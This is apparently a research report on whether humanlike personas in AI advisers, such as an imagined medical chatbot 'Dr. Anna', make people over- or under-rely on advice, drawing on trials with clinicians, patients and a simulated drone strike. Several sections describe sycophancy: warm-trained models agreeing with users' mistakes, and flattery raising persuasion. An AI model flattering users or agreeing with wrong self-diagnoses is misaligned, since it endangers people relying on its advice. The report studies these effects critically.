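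Designers may be able to do better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes research suggesting that agreeing with a user's mistake, flattering the user and being truthful appear to correspond to separate patterns of activity inside models. If so, designers should be able to reduce one without changing the others. Shi and colleagues attempted this more crudely by varying tone, and their models remained highly sycophantic.

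Another approach is to settle the advice first and add warmth afterward. In the quiz experiment, the chatbot's warm answers were rewrites of neutral ones. A company could build a product the same way, with one step to decide what Maria should do and another to add sympathy. The second step could still soften "go today" into "you might want to get it checked", so the company would have to verify that the recommendation hadn't changed.

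### What a rule on warmth would have to cover

If a regulator made the company delete Dr. Anna's name, title and photograph, the underlying model would stay the same. If it had learned to agree with users who were sad and mistaken, it would still do so under the name "Symptom Checker". Even a rule requiring a neutral tone might not help, because the company could keep a model trained to be warm and remove the sympathy from its replies before Maria saw them. The rule would also forbid a product that worked out its advice neutrally and then added a kind sentence, even though that product might be more accurate.

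A rule aimed at this problem would therefore have to require tests of the model's answers. The tests would need to include upset users, users who state a wrong diagnosis, and conversations long enough for sycophancy to develop. A hospital that fine-tuned a model to sound more caring would have to repeat the tests, because the supplier's results would describe the original model.

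## Whether removing the features would improve calibration

Even if a trial showed that people follow Dr. Anna more readily than a plain Symptom Checker, the plain version might not leave them better calibrated, because removing the persona could change their decisions in several ways. The table starts with the persona from the 100-case example and shows how often people follow advice that contradicts their own judgment. All the figures are invented.

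| Version | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the persona | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Plain, if people become more discerning | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Plain, if people become warier of all advice | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Plain, if the adviser now seems objective | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

People might become more discerning if the persona's charm had been stopping them from questioning doubtful advice. This is the only change in the table that would help users of both good and bad advisers. If people instead become warier of all advice, overreliance falls by the same amount, but underreliance rises. Researchers could not tell these two results apart by giving people only wrong advice, because people follow 40% of it in both cases.

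Removing the features could also raise deference. In the experiments on algorithm appreciation, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, so a plain program might seem more authoritative than a chatty one. If so, both rates would rise, mostly among people who say the adviser is impartial or seldom wrong. Removal might also change nothing, as the experiment with two voices and eight diagnoses suggests.

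### The SAM experiment

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, varied an adviser's appearance and voice and measured how well people told its right advice from its wrong advice. They recruited 98 undergraduates in Western Australia and analysed data from 93. Each participant viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and judged whether each was a warship or a merchant vessel and which of eight directions it was heading in. An adviser called SAM (Ship Automated Modelling) suggested an answer, which the participant could accept or replace before seeing whether they were right.

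SAM was right half the time. It made no mistakes in clear weather, was right about half the ships in haze and was always wrong in fog. The researchers told everyone that it performed poorly in haze and fog, but not how often it was right.

Some participants saw SAM as a humanoid robot, which 50 other people had picked from ten faces as the most competent and trustworthy. The rest saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each participant also heard one of three versions of the same man's voice:

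- a monotone;
- a voice that rose and fell at random;
- a voice that fell when SAM was right and rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

The main measure was d′ ("d-prime"), which is closely related to discrimination. It converts the shares of right and wrong advice a person accepts into positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Someone who accepts 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice scores about 2.1, while someone who accepts 99% and 1% scores about 4.7.

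| Version of SAM | d′ | Trust questionnaire | Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 | 4.93 | 5.17 |
| Humanoid robot | 3.06 | 4.93 | 5.36 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 | 4.55 | 4.99 |
| Random rises and falls | 2.16 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| Informative rises and falls | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.79 |

Appearance made no detectable difference to d′ scores, which were about 3.7 times as likely if the robot and the lens had the same effect as if their effects differed. The informative voice helped participants greatly. The random voice didn't help them, although they thought it sounded more human than the monotone.

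Carter and colleagues had predicted this from their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. In the model, trust is a person's confidence that they can predict when a machine will fail, and people revise their expectations as they see how it performs. On this account, a feature improves calibration only if it helps people predict errors. SAM's face, like Dr. Anna's photograph, was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so it couldn't help people decide whether to accept the advice, but they could tell which part to check from a rising tone on the word "warship".

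The experiment tested this idea under very favourable conditions. The informative voice marked every error and never raised a false alarm, which no real adviser can do. Only the participants who heard this voice practised telling its two tones apart beforehand. The test of appearance was also weak. Participants did not rate the robot as more humanlike than the lens, although 17 other people who saw both pictures did. Every version of the adviser had the name SAM and a man's recorded voice, so no participant used one without persona features.

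Still, the result raises a problem for rules that restrict features by type. Rising and falling intonation is a humanlike feature, and a rule requiring a flat voice would have banned the version of SAM that people used best. Supporters of restriction can reply that the words "not sure" on the screen might have worked just as well. According to the model, people can use information about errors in any form, so this should be true. Carter and colleagues did not include a version that could test it.

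### What people learn from an adviser's record

The model also predicts that a humanlike appearance may raise trust at first, but the effect will fade as people see how the machine performs. SAM's users saw the right answer after every ship, but Maria may consult Dr. Anna only once, and if she stays at home and her leg gets better, she won't find out whether she had a small clot.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much such feedback matters. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, said how confident they were, and then received advice on five of the questions. About half of them discussed each of the five in a chat with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on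 the student, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for a wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure of (95% confident on average). The table shows how often these students gave up their right answer for the model's wrong one.

| | After four conversations in which the model was right | After four in which it was wrong |
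|---|---|---|
| The student saw the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| The student saw no correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People relied much more on the model that had been right when they received feedback, but without feedback they did not learn to distrust the one that had been wrong. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so there is evidence only that they couldn't tell the two models apart, not that they preferred the worse one.

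All four figures measure overreliance, because the model was wrong in every final conversation. The highest figure comes from the students who had the most reason to trust the model. They had learned that it was usually right, but that did not warn them that it was wrong about the question in front of them. A good record can therefore improve calibration in general and still leave people worse off when the model is wrong. To catch a single error, they would need a cue like SAM's rising tone.

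Jones and colleagues did not vary persona features, so their results can't show what removing those features would do. The results do show that an unnamed adviser in a chat window can persuade a sizeable share of people to abandon something they know.

Flattery, however, may be one part of a warm manner that matters. The researchers had a language model label 3,563 conversations from four experiments for 14 features, such as mathematics, appeals to authority and false statements. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds that they ended up agreeing with it were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how that person had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. Showing a personal interest in the user had no reliable association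 with success, so the finding doesn't extend to warmth in general.

Removing flattery might not reduce a model's influence much. In the fourth experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. GPT-5 still persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, though it was mostly arguing for right answers.

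That experiment also bears on whether a plain machine seems more objective. Human advisers won over only 50% of people in the same position. Participants were not told what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long and used far more mathematics, so its higher success rate may not mean that people give more weight to machines. About half of the people with a human adviser wrongly thought it was an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as those who thought it was human. The messages themselves seem to have mattered more than whether people thought a human or an AI wrote them.

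### Taking humanlike language out

A persona's photograph is simple to delete, but its wording also makes it humanlike. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 ways to make a language model's replies less humanlike. The researchers drew on 20 earlier papers and asked 350 people to rewrite replies from a set of 700. Common changes were to delete "I" and "my", cut apologies and sympathy, avoid verbs such as "think" and "understand", remove questions about the user's feelings and state that the system is an AI.

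One phrase can need several of these changes. Removing the pronoun, the empathy and the follow-up question from "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" would leave nothing. Edits can also fail, as when one participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 so that it claimed to have been "a young AI" in those years.

Some of the changes could make advice worse. Participants deleted expressions of uncertainty, the written equivalent of SAM's rising tone, because doubt seemed human to them. Even a numerical confidence score suggested a mind assessing itself. They also cut direct advice such as "you need to". Without it, Maria could be told a fact about blood clots but not advised to have a scan.

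Participants also saw mistakes as humanlike, and corrected spelling and facts to make replies seem more mechanical. Cheng and colleagues connect this with automation bias, since people expect machines not to make mistakes. If so, a reply without humanlike features might look more reliable than it is. This is the most plausible way removing a persona could increase deference, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

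They also did not measure whether any of the changes affected people's decisions. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less humanlike, which is only a first step. The quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect on decisions. In it, warmth seemed to raise agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so removing it might make people agree less often without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

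A designer could go further and remove the conversation. The other students in Jones and colleagues' third experiment received a one-line hint, "The correct answer is", followed by the answer. In the final round, where the advice was always wrong, 17% of them adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Overreliance was therefore lower without the conversation, but it is only one measure of success.

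The first four rounds also included right advice. Among students who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, conversations persuaded 81% when the model argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. The hints persuaded 25% and 32%. Without the conversation, students followed right advice less often by 56 percentage points and wrong advice by only 16, and they no longer followed right advice more often than wrong advice. People seem to have used the model's arguments to judge whether it was right. The hint removed those arguments as well as the chatty manner, and different students received the right and wrong advice, so this isn't a clean test of either the arguments or the manner. But it suggests that a plain adviser should keep its explanations.

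### Other remedies

Companies and regulators that want to reduce overreliance have alternatives to removing the persona, but these should also be judged by their effect on both kinds of error.

Stating uncertainty is the remedy closest to what worked in the SAM experiment, and its value depends on how well the stated uncertainty tracks the adviser's errors. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their review of overreliance that a language model's uncertainty is still hard to compute reliably, and that training tends to favour confident answers. An adviser that sounded unsure about everything would only make people warier, and one that sounded sure of its worst mistakes could make them worse at telling good advice from bad.

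Showing people a numerical score may not help either. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI gave its verdict and, in one experiment, a score for how similar the faces were. People who could ask for the score did so in about 13% of cases, mostly, it seems, when they already doubted the verdict. They then followed the AI less often, which made them less accurate when it was right. The AI made too few errors to show whether this helped when it was wrong. However, a similarity score is not quite a statement of confidence, and it did not explain the verdict.

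Links to sources help only if people read them. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot gave links with every answer, including the wrong ones, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited were ones it had linked to. Consulting another AI predicted better answers, but looking things up independently did not. The quiz design partly explains this result, because the researchers used the most common mistakes in search results as the wrong answers. But searching can mislead people elsewhere too. Yazan and colleagues cite a series of five experiments in which it made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news as true.

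Forced reflection means making people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring an extra click or showing an explanation only on request. The evidence for it is mixed. Kokje and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which several such methods, taken together, reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations immediately. In another study they describe, by Papenkordt, people who asked for explanations followed the AI more, which reduced underreliance but not overreliance.

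Delayed advice gives people a chance to form their own view first. In one of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict, and they asked for it in 27% of cases. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In those cases, people did slightly worse than when they always saw its verdict, because they missed good advice. When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

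In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from their answer. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions, with totals summed from the paper's figures.

| | Verdict shown with the photographs | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and never saw its verdict | – | 1.9% |
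| Total errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. This fits the experiment with optional advice reasonably well, but here both overreliance and underreliance fell among people who saw a verdict. Part of the gain was lost because nothing prompted people to reconsider when they and the AI had made the same mistake. The difference in overall accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

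The second experiment also gives an unusually direct measure of discrimination. When the AI contradicted people's first answers, they switched to 59% of its right verdicts and 16% of its wrong ones, a gap of 43 percentage points. Most adults have far more practice recognizing faces than blood clots, and someone without a sound first opinion would probably gain less from being asked for one.

All of these remedies are compatible with a persona. Dr. Anna could ask Maria what she thinks is wrong before offering an opinion, and the question might feel less like a test to Maria than if she read it on a form.

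### An experiment that would settle the question

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) comes closest so far to testing whether removing the features would improve calibration. In the study, 61 community health workers in rural India saw pictures of chats with four chatbots and said whether they would follow the advice, half of which was wrong. Info-Bot had a robot icon and an impersonal tone. ASHA-Friend-Bot (an ASHA is a community health worker) presented advice as the story of a fellow worker, such as "Radhika, an ASHA in your area". Health-Dept-Bot displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines, and the fourth bot cited what most local workers did.

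The workers liked ASHA-Friend-Bot best, but often followed it when it was wrong. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, especially in difficult cases, when it came from Health-Dept-Bot, which they liked least. These results count against letting users' preferences decide the design. They also complicate the idea that signs of authority are the most dangerous persona features. However, the workers may have noticed when a bot misquoted official guidelines, which they had trained on, whereas a patient could not check a false "Dr." title in that way.

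The study's design suits the question, but its sample is too small to settle it. The workers made 244 decisions, so each chatbot's rate of overreliance is based on only about 30 answers. The chatbots also differed in more than persona, since a story about Radhika implies that somebody tried the advice and was satisfied. The workers judged still pictures, which kept the content identical but left out the conversation.

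A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to a humanlike or plain AI adviser and give both groups the same recommendations, including mistakes that real models make. The participants should be the people who would use the system. Researchers can't ethically give patients bad advice about their own care, but they could ask patients at a vascular clinic to judge past cases with known outcomes, and correct the bad advice before anyone leaves. They should also test doctors, since the same change in how much people defer to the adviser can help a novice and harm an expert.

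Some participants should answer before they see the advice, and others should see it from the start. Nobody should learn the right answers until the end, because Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback would make people more cautious than they would otherwise be. Participants should be able to ask questions, but the researchers should fix the recommendation in advance and check the transcripts for changes in substance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's influence can build up over many turns, so the researchers should also record when participants make up their minds.

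The main outcome would be discrimination, which takes a lot of data to measure. If people follow about half of all advice that contradicts them, a study needs about 3,100 disagreements between person and adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in discrimination. It needs only a quarter as many to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point rise in deference to right and wrong advice alike. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. This may be one reason there is more evidence about deference than about discrimination.

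The researchers should also report d′, because discrimination can shrink when people follow nearly all advice. Someone who follows 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 0.5. If a persona made her follow 95% of the right advice without affecting her ability to judge it, she would follow about 87% of the wrong advice. Her discrimination would fall from 20 percentage points to 8, while her d′ stayed the same. She would need a reason to be more cautious, but might not need help telling good advice from bad.

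A useful second comparison would also show half of each group an honest indication of how sure the adviser is. If Carter and colleagues' model is right, this will improve discrimination by the same amount with and without the persona, and regulators could require the indication without restricting humanlike features. The case for restriction would be strongest if the indication worked for the plain adviser but not for the humanlike one, because that would mean people follow Dr. Anna even when she says she isn't sure.

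## Evidence from medicine

Nobody appears to have run that experiment with doctors or patients. Medical trials of wrong AI advice mostly test clinicians, while studies of humanlike advisers mostly test patients or people imagining that they are patients. Results from one group may not apply to the other. A radiologist has years of training that Maria lacks, and may learn from a later biopsy whether a diagnosis was right, whereas Maria may never find out whether she had a clot. The radiologist also works with software that marks up an image, while Maria has only a chat window.

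### Clinicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, while the other half had error-free recommendations.

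Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Reading a flawed answer probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's recommendations were correct and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

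However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Physicians did worse with partly wrong advice than with correct advice, but some of the difference may come from the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to decide from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. Participants judged six images alone and then six with an AI recommendation, without knowing that half of the recommendations were wrong. They agreed with the wrong recommendations about 39% of the time, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. The rate was 46% among people without certified training in wound care and 29% among those with it.

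Some of these people would have made the same mistake alone, so 39% overstates how often the AI misled them. But Kücking and colleagues point out that the non-specialists, who could gain most from the system, were also the most likely to accept its errors. A rule that made everyone warier would protect non-specialists from wrong advice, but they would also lose the most help.

Experience did not fully protect radiologists from wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

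An AI can also reinforce an error a doctor has already made. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model.

Suppose that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the pathologist estimates 35% and the AI estimates 40%. The AI's estimate seems to confirm the pathologist's, though both are far too high. The mistake could harm the patient, because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells. If a sample has too few and nobody notices, the test may miss a mutation.

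Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much the pathologist's own figure and the AI's each contributed to the final answer. Pathologists gave the AI more weight when it shared their error. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the pathologist's and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.60 for the AI's figure and 0.25 for the pathologist's. When the two figures were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. A ten-second timer made pathologists rely on the AI more overall but, unexpectedly, weakened this pattern. The analysis covered only images that the pathologists ended up getting wrong, so it doesn't show how often such false confirmation happens.

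The result resembles sycophancy, but the software had no access to the pathologist's first estimate and agreed with it only by coincidence. Even a plain, impartial tool can give users the same false reassurance as a flattering one.

Clinicians also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors used an AI to help them look for signs of disease in the gullet. Correct AI suggestions led them to fix a wrong diagnosis in about 8% of decisions, but in 16% they disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong.

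Clinicians also sometimes accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 recommendations each, 11 of them wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them, compared with about 84% of the correct ones. They did so even though they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct.

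### Clinical errors without a persona

Unlike Dr. Anna, the image tools in these experiments had no name, face or friendly manner, yet they still misled clinicians. Kücking and colleagues' program displayed a photograph of the wound with a short result. Rosbach and colleagues' displayed a percentage, two sample cells and coloured dots on the tissue. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students became 9.6 percentage points less accurate after wrong feedback that consisted of a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the scan) and a yes-or-no verdict.

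ChatGPT is a less clear case because it has no medical title, but its fluent, conversational writing is somewhat humanlike. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no trial that varied an AI adviser's own persona features with practising clinicians. The closest experiments varied the supposed source of the advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received advice attributed to either "CHEST-AI" or an experienced radiologist called "Dr. S. Johnson". *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment, found that physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. This gives some reason to doubt that a human name would make physicians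 much more likely to follow advice, although "Dr. S. Johnson", unlike Dr. Anna, was presented as a real colleague.

A ban on persona features would have prevented none of clinicians' errors with the image tools. It might prevent future errors if hospitals adopt advisers with faces and voices, and if these prove to increase overreliance. Clinicians would probably lose little from a ban, because no trial shows that a persona helps them accept good advice. But the endoscopy result means such a benefit is still possible, and a ban would block it before anyone had tested for it. The greater danger may be that a hospital assumes a tool without a persona is safe and spends less on training staff to find its mistakes.

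### Patients' trust and acceptance

Studies with patients vary persona features but seldom record decisions. In *Who is more trustworthy?*, Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026) studied AI "doctors" that handle triage, judging what kind of care a patient needs. In their second study, 210 people viewed screenshots of a headache consultation with either a human doctor or one of two AI versions. One AI version had a name and a first-person introduction, the other had neither, and both had a humanlike face.

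People rated how close they felt to the doctor on a seven-point scale. The more humanlike AI scored 5.59, almost the same as the human doctor's 5.69, while the less humanlike one scored 3.99. The difference between the two AI versions is large for a name and some first-person text. But the scale also covered whether the doctor could understand and empathize with the patient, so it may partly measure anthropomorphism itself. The study did not compare the two AI versions on trust or decisions, and because both had a face, it did not test a plain design.

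Chen and colleagues' third study suggests that a persona may matter less in more serious consultations. For symptoms of a cold, people felt 2.0 points closer to the more humanlike AI than to the less humanlike one. For symptoms that suggested HIV, the gap was 1.1 points, and people felt much closer to the human doctor than to either AI.

For *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* (2023), Li, Luximon and Zhang showed 103 people videos of a fictional patient using a chatbot that directs people to a suitable doctor. Humanlike wording raised viewers' sense of human contact from 4.41 to 5.41, and changing the chatbot's appearance from least to most humanlike raised it from 4.72 to 5.19. Viewers who felt more of this contact also trusted the chatbot more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to disclose information to it. Both links are correlations,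 and the participants received no advice themselves, so the study could not test whether they would follow it.

Patients were most enthusiastic about an avatar of their own surgeon. In *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025) built the avatar from photographs and a 15-second voice recording of a plastic surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. Thirty of the surgeon's patients asked it about recovery after an operation, and it replied with pre-recorded videos on ten topics. All 30 found the avatar trustworthy and its information believable, though only 23% found it hard to tell from a real person.

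This shows that patients can accept a very humanlike adviser they know to be artificial. However, the face may not fully explain their trust, because they already knew the surgeon, they were at a famous hospital, and the surgical team had approved every answer. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a leaflet with the same answers would have earned as much trust. Milford and colleagues' worry that a humanlike AI competes with the real doctor also applies here in an unusual form, because the avatar benefits from trust the surgeon earned in person.

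### Why trust does not show better decisions

Trust helps patients when the advice is right. The surgeon's avatar gave vetted answers, so its patients were probably correct to believe it. But the study included no deliberately wrong answers, so it could not test whether patients would notice one. If the team had mistakenly recorded the wrong instructions for surgical drain care, the same familiar face would have delivered them. For two of the 300 questions, the avatar gave an answer that didn't match the question, and every patient still called it trustworthy. Two mismatches are too few to prove much, but they illustrate that a perfect trust rating can coexist with errors.

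The review *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents* reports that 49 of 73 studies with patients found humanlike traits critical to their acceptance of health chatbots. Acceptance is also a weak measure, because a patient who is willing to use a chatbot may not make better decisions with it.

Trust ratings are also hard to compare. Of the 40 studies reviewed in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich et al., 2025), only 15 defined trust explicitly, and no two used the same definition. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily make people reject advice. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil et al., 2026), 489 people imagined seeing an eye doctor. They trusted the doctor's decisions less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis to the doctor than when it had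 only highlighted features in the images (5.00 versus 5.37 out of 7), but their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) asked 494 Americans without medical training to decide whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed medical care. A mock symptom checker then gave the opposite answer, and the participants decided again. Its screen showed a photograph of a physician, an icon for AI or a company logo.

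Overall, 77.7% of participants switched to the program's answer, including 19 of the 34 who had been completely certain of their own. The photograph had no detectable effect on their decisions or trust. If about 78% followed the version with the logo, the data are compatible with 70% to 87% following the version with the physician. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues likewise detected no effect of voice on self-diagnosis, but Pak and colleagues found that a doctor's photograph increased dependence. Kopka and colleagues had many more participants than Pak and colleagues, but each participant made only one decision, about athlete's foot. Self-care was sufficient and seeing a doctor was also reasonable, so the experiment can't show whether the photograph affects people's ability to reject dangerous advice.

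### A warm adviser that is wrong and a cold one that is right

Suppose Maria does have a clot, which could travel to her lungs and kill her. She tells Dr. Anna that she has probably pulled a muscle. Dr. Anna kindly replies that this sounds likely after a long flight and that Maria should rest the leg for a few days. Maria had been about to phone a clinic, but she is relieved and decides not to.

The wrong advice endangers Maria. The persona contributes to that danger if she would have doubted the same advice from a plain Symptom Checker, or if training the model to be warm made it agree with her. Otherwise, removing the name and face would not help. Most of Kopka and colleagues' participants followed the advice of a program with no human face, and many patients in Maria's position would presumably do the same.

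Now suppose Maria uses the plain Symptom Checker, and it correctly recommends a same-day ultrasound. She assumes such programs send everybody to hospital. The message doesn't address her fear or her lack of childcare, so she decides to wait until Monday.

A persona might have persuaded her, but there is little evidence for this. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labeled as written by an AI, or by a human with AI help, than when it was labeled as written by a human alone. Dr. Anna is also openly an AI, so the persona might not make up for the lower ratings that come with an AI label.

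How realistic the persona looks may matter too. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, had 650 people watch instructions for recovering from dental surgery. Viewers' stated intention to follow the instructions was about 6.5 out of 7 with either a real person or a nearly photographic avatar, and 6.27 with a cartoonlike avatar. Viewers understood the instructions equally well in every version. The study had no text-only version, so it doesn't show whether either avatar works better than plain text.

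In both of Maria's cases, the patient stays at home with a clot, so it makes sense to count the two failures together. Imagine 1,000 patients who all need a scan. The plain adviser sends 900 of them for one and wrongly reassures the other 100. Suppose that 70% of patients follow its advice and the rest do the opposite, and that adding a persona raises the 70% to 75%. These figures are invented. The last two rows add a real figure, the 8.6-point increase in errors on medical questions that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warm training.

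| Adviser | Correctly sent for a scan | Wrongly reassured | Patients who get a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 100 | 660 |
| Persona, same advice | 900 | 100 | 700 |
| Persona, warm-trained model | 814 | 186 | 657 |
| Persona that persuades nobody, warm-trained model | 814 | 186 | 626 |

If the advice stays the same, 40 more patients get a scan with the persona than without it. Another 45 of the patients the adviser sends for a scan go, but another 5 of those it wrongly reassures stay at home. The extra errors from warm training more than cancel this gain. If the persona doesn't make anyone more likely to follow advice, which Kopka and colleagues' result does not rule out, 34 fewer patients get a scan because of warm training. A full count would also include the many people with sore calves who have no clot, some of whom would have needless scans.

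### What a restriction would change for patients

Banning false medical titles would remove a claim that could make Maria think a licensed doctor vouches for the advice. Patients would lose little, since none of these studies shows that they need an AI to call itself a doctor.

A ban on names and faces looks less useful. Judging by Kopka and colleagues' evidence, removing a physician's photograph would not noticeably change how many people follow advice. It could make patients feel less close to the adviser, and some might stop using it as a result. A ban that covered speaking avatars would also rule out ones like the surgeon's, which several patients found easier to follow than written instructions. A hospital could offer some of that benefit with a plain voice, or a video of the real surgeon covering the topics every patient asks about.

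Restricting warmth could do more good, and more harm, than restricting other persona features. Limits on warm training could protect patients like Maria in the first case. Removing only the kind words would not protect them, and might discourage some patients like Maria in the second case from getting care. A required test of how often the finished system reassures people who need urgent care would address the first case more directly, and would fit better in device guidance than in medical-title laws. In the second case, the plain adviser could do more for Maria without a persona by explaining what a clot can do and offering to book the scan.

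## Evidence from law and defense

The medical experiments did not establish how much a persona adds to the influence an adviser has without one. An experiment on a simulated drone strike measured this directly by giving people the same kind of advice from robots that differed in how human they looked and sounded.

### A robot's advice on whether to fire

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone that visited 12 places. At each one, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then either fired a missile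 or withdrew.

To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot warned that it could make mistakes. It did not analyse the photographs, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer half the time, whether or not that answer was right.

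In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized talking humanoid robot that was either physically present or projected. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed 58.3% of their classifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Physical presence made no detectable difference.

The second experiment tested three virtual robots on 423 American adults online. Two reacted aloud to each decision, with lines such as "I don't agree" and "I think that's the right choice". The third explained the task aloud at the start but then gave its opinions in a text box.

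| Version | Humanlike body | Speech during the task | Rated human likeness (1 to 5) | Classifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | Yes | Yes | 2.61 | 67.9% |
| Talking machine | No | Yes | 2.54 | 68.9% |
| Mostly silent machine | No | No | 2.30 | 65.1% |

Speech raised the reversal rate by 3.8 percentage points, while giving the talking machine a human body lowered it by 1 point, so if either feature had an effect, it was speech. Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant effect for both talking versions, but their test compares people's responses to disagreement with their responses to agreement. Among the disagreements alone, chance could explain the differences, because each version produced roughly 830 disagreements and the margin of error on the difference between two versions is therefore at least 4.5 points. On the decision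 to fire, the talking humanoid's effect was borderline (p = 0.050) and the talking machine's was not significant.

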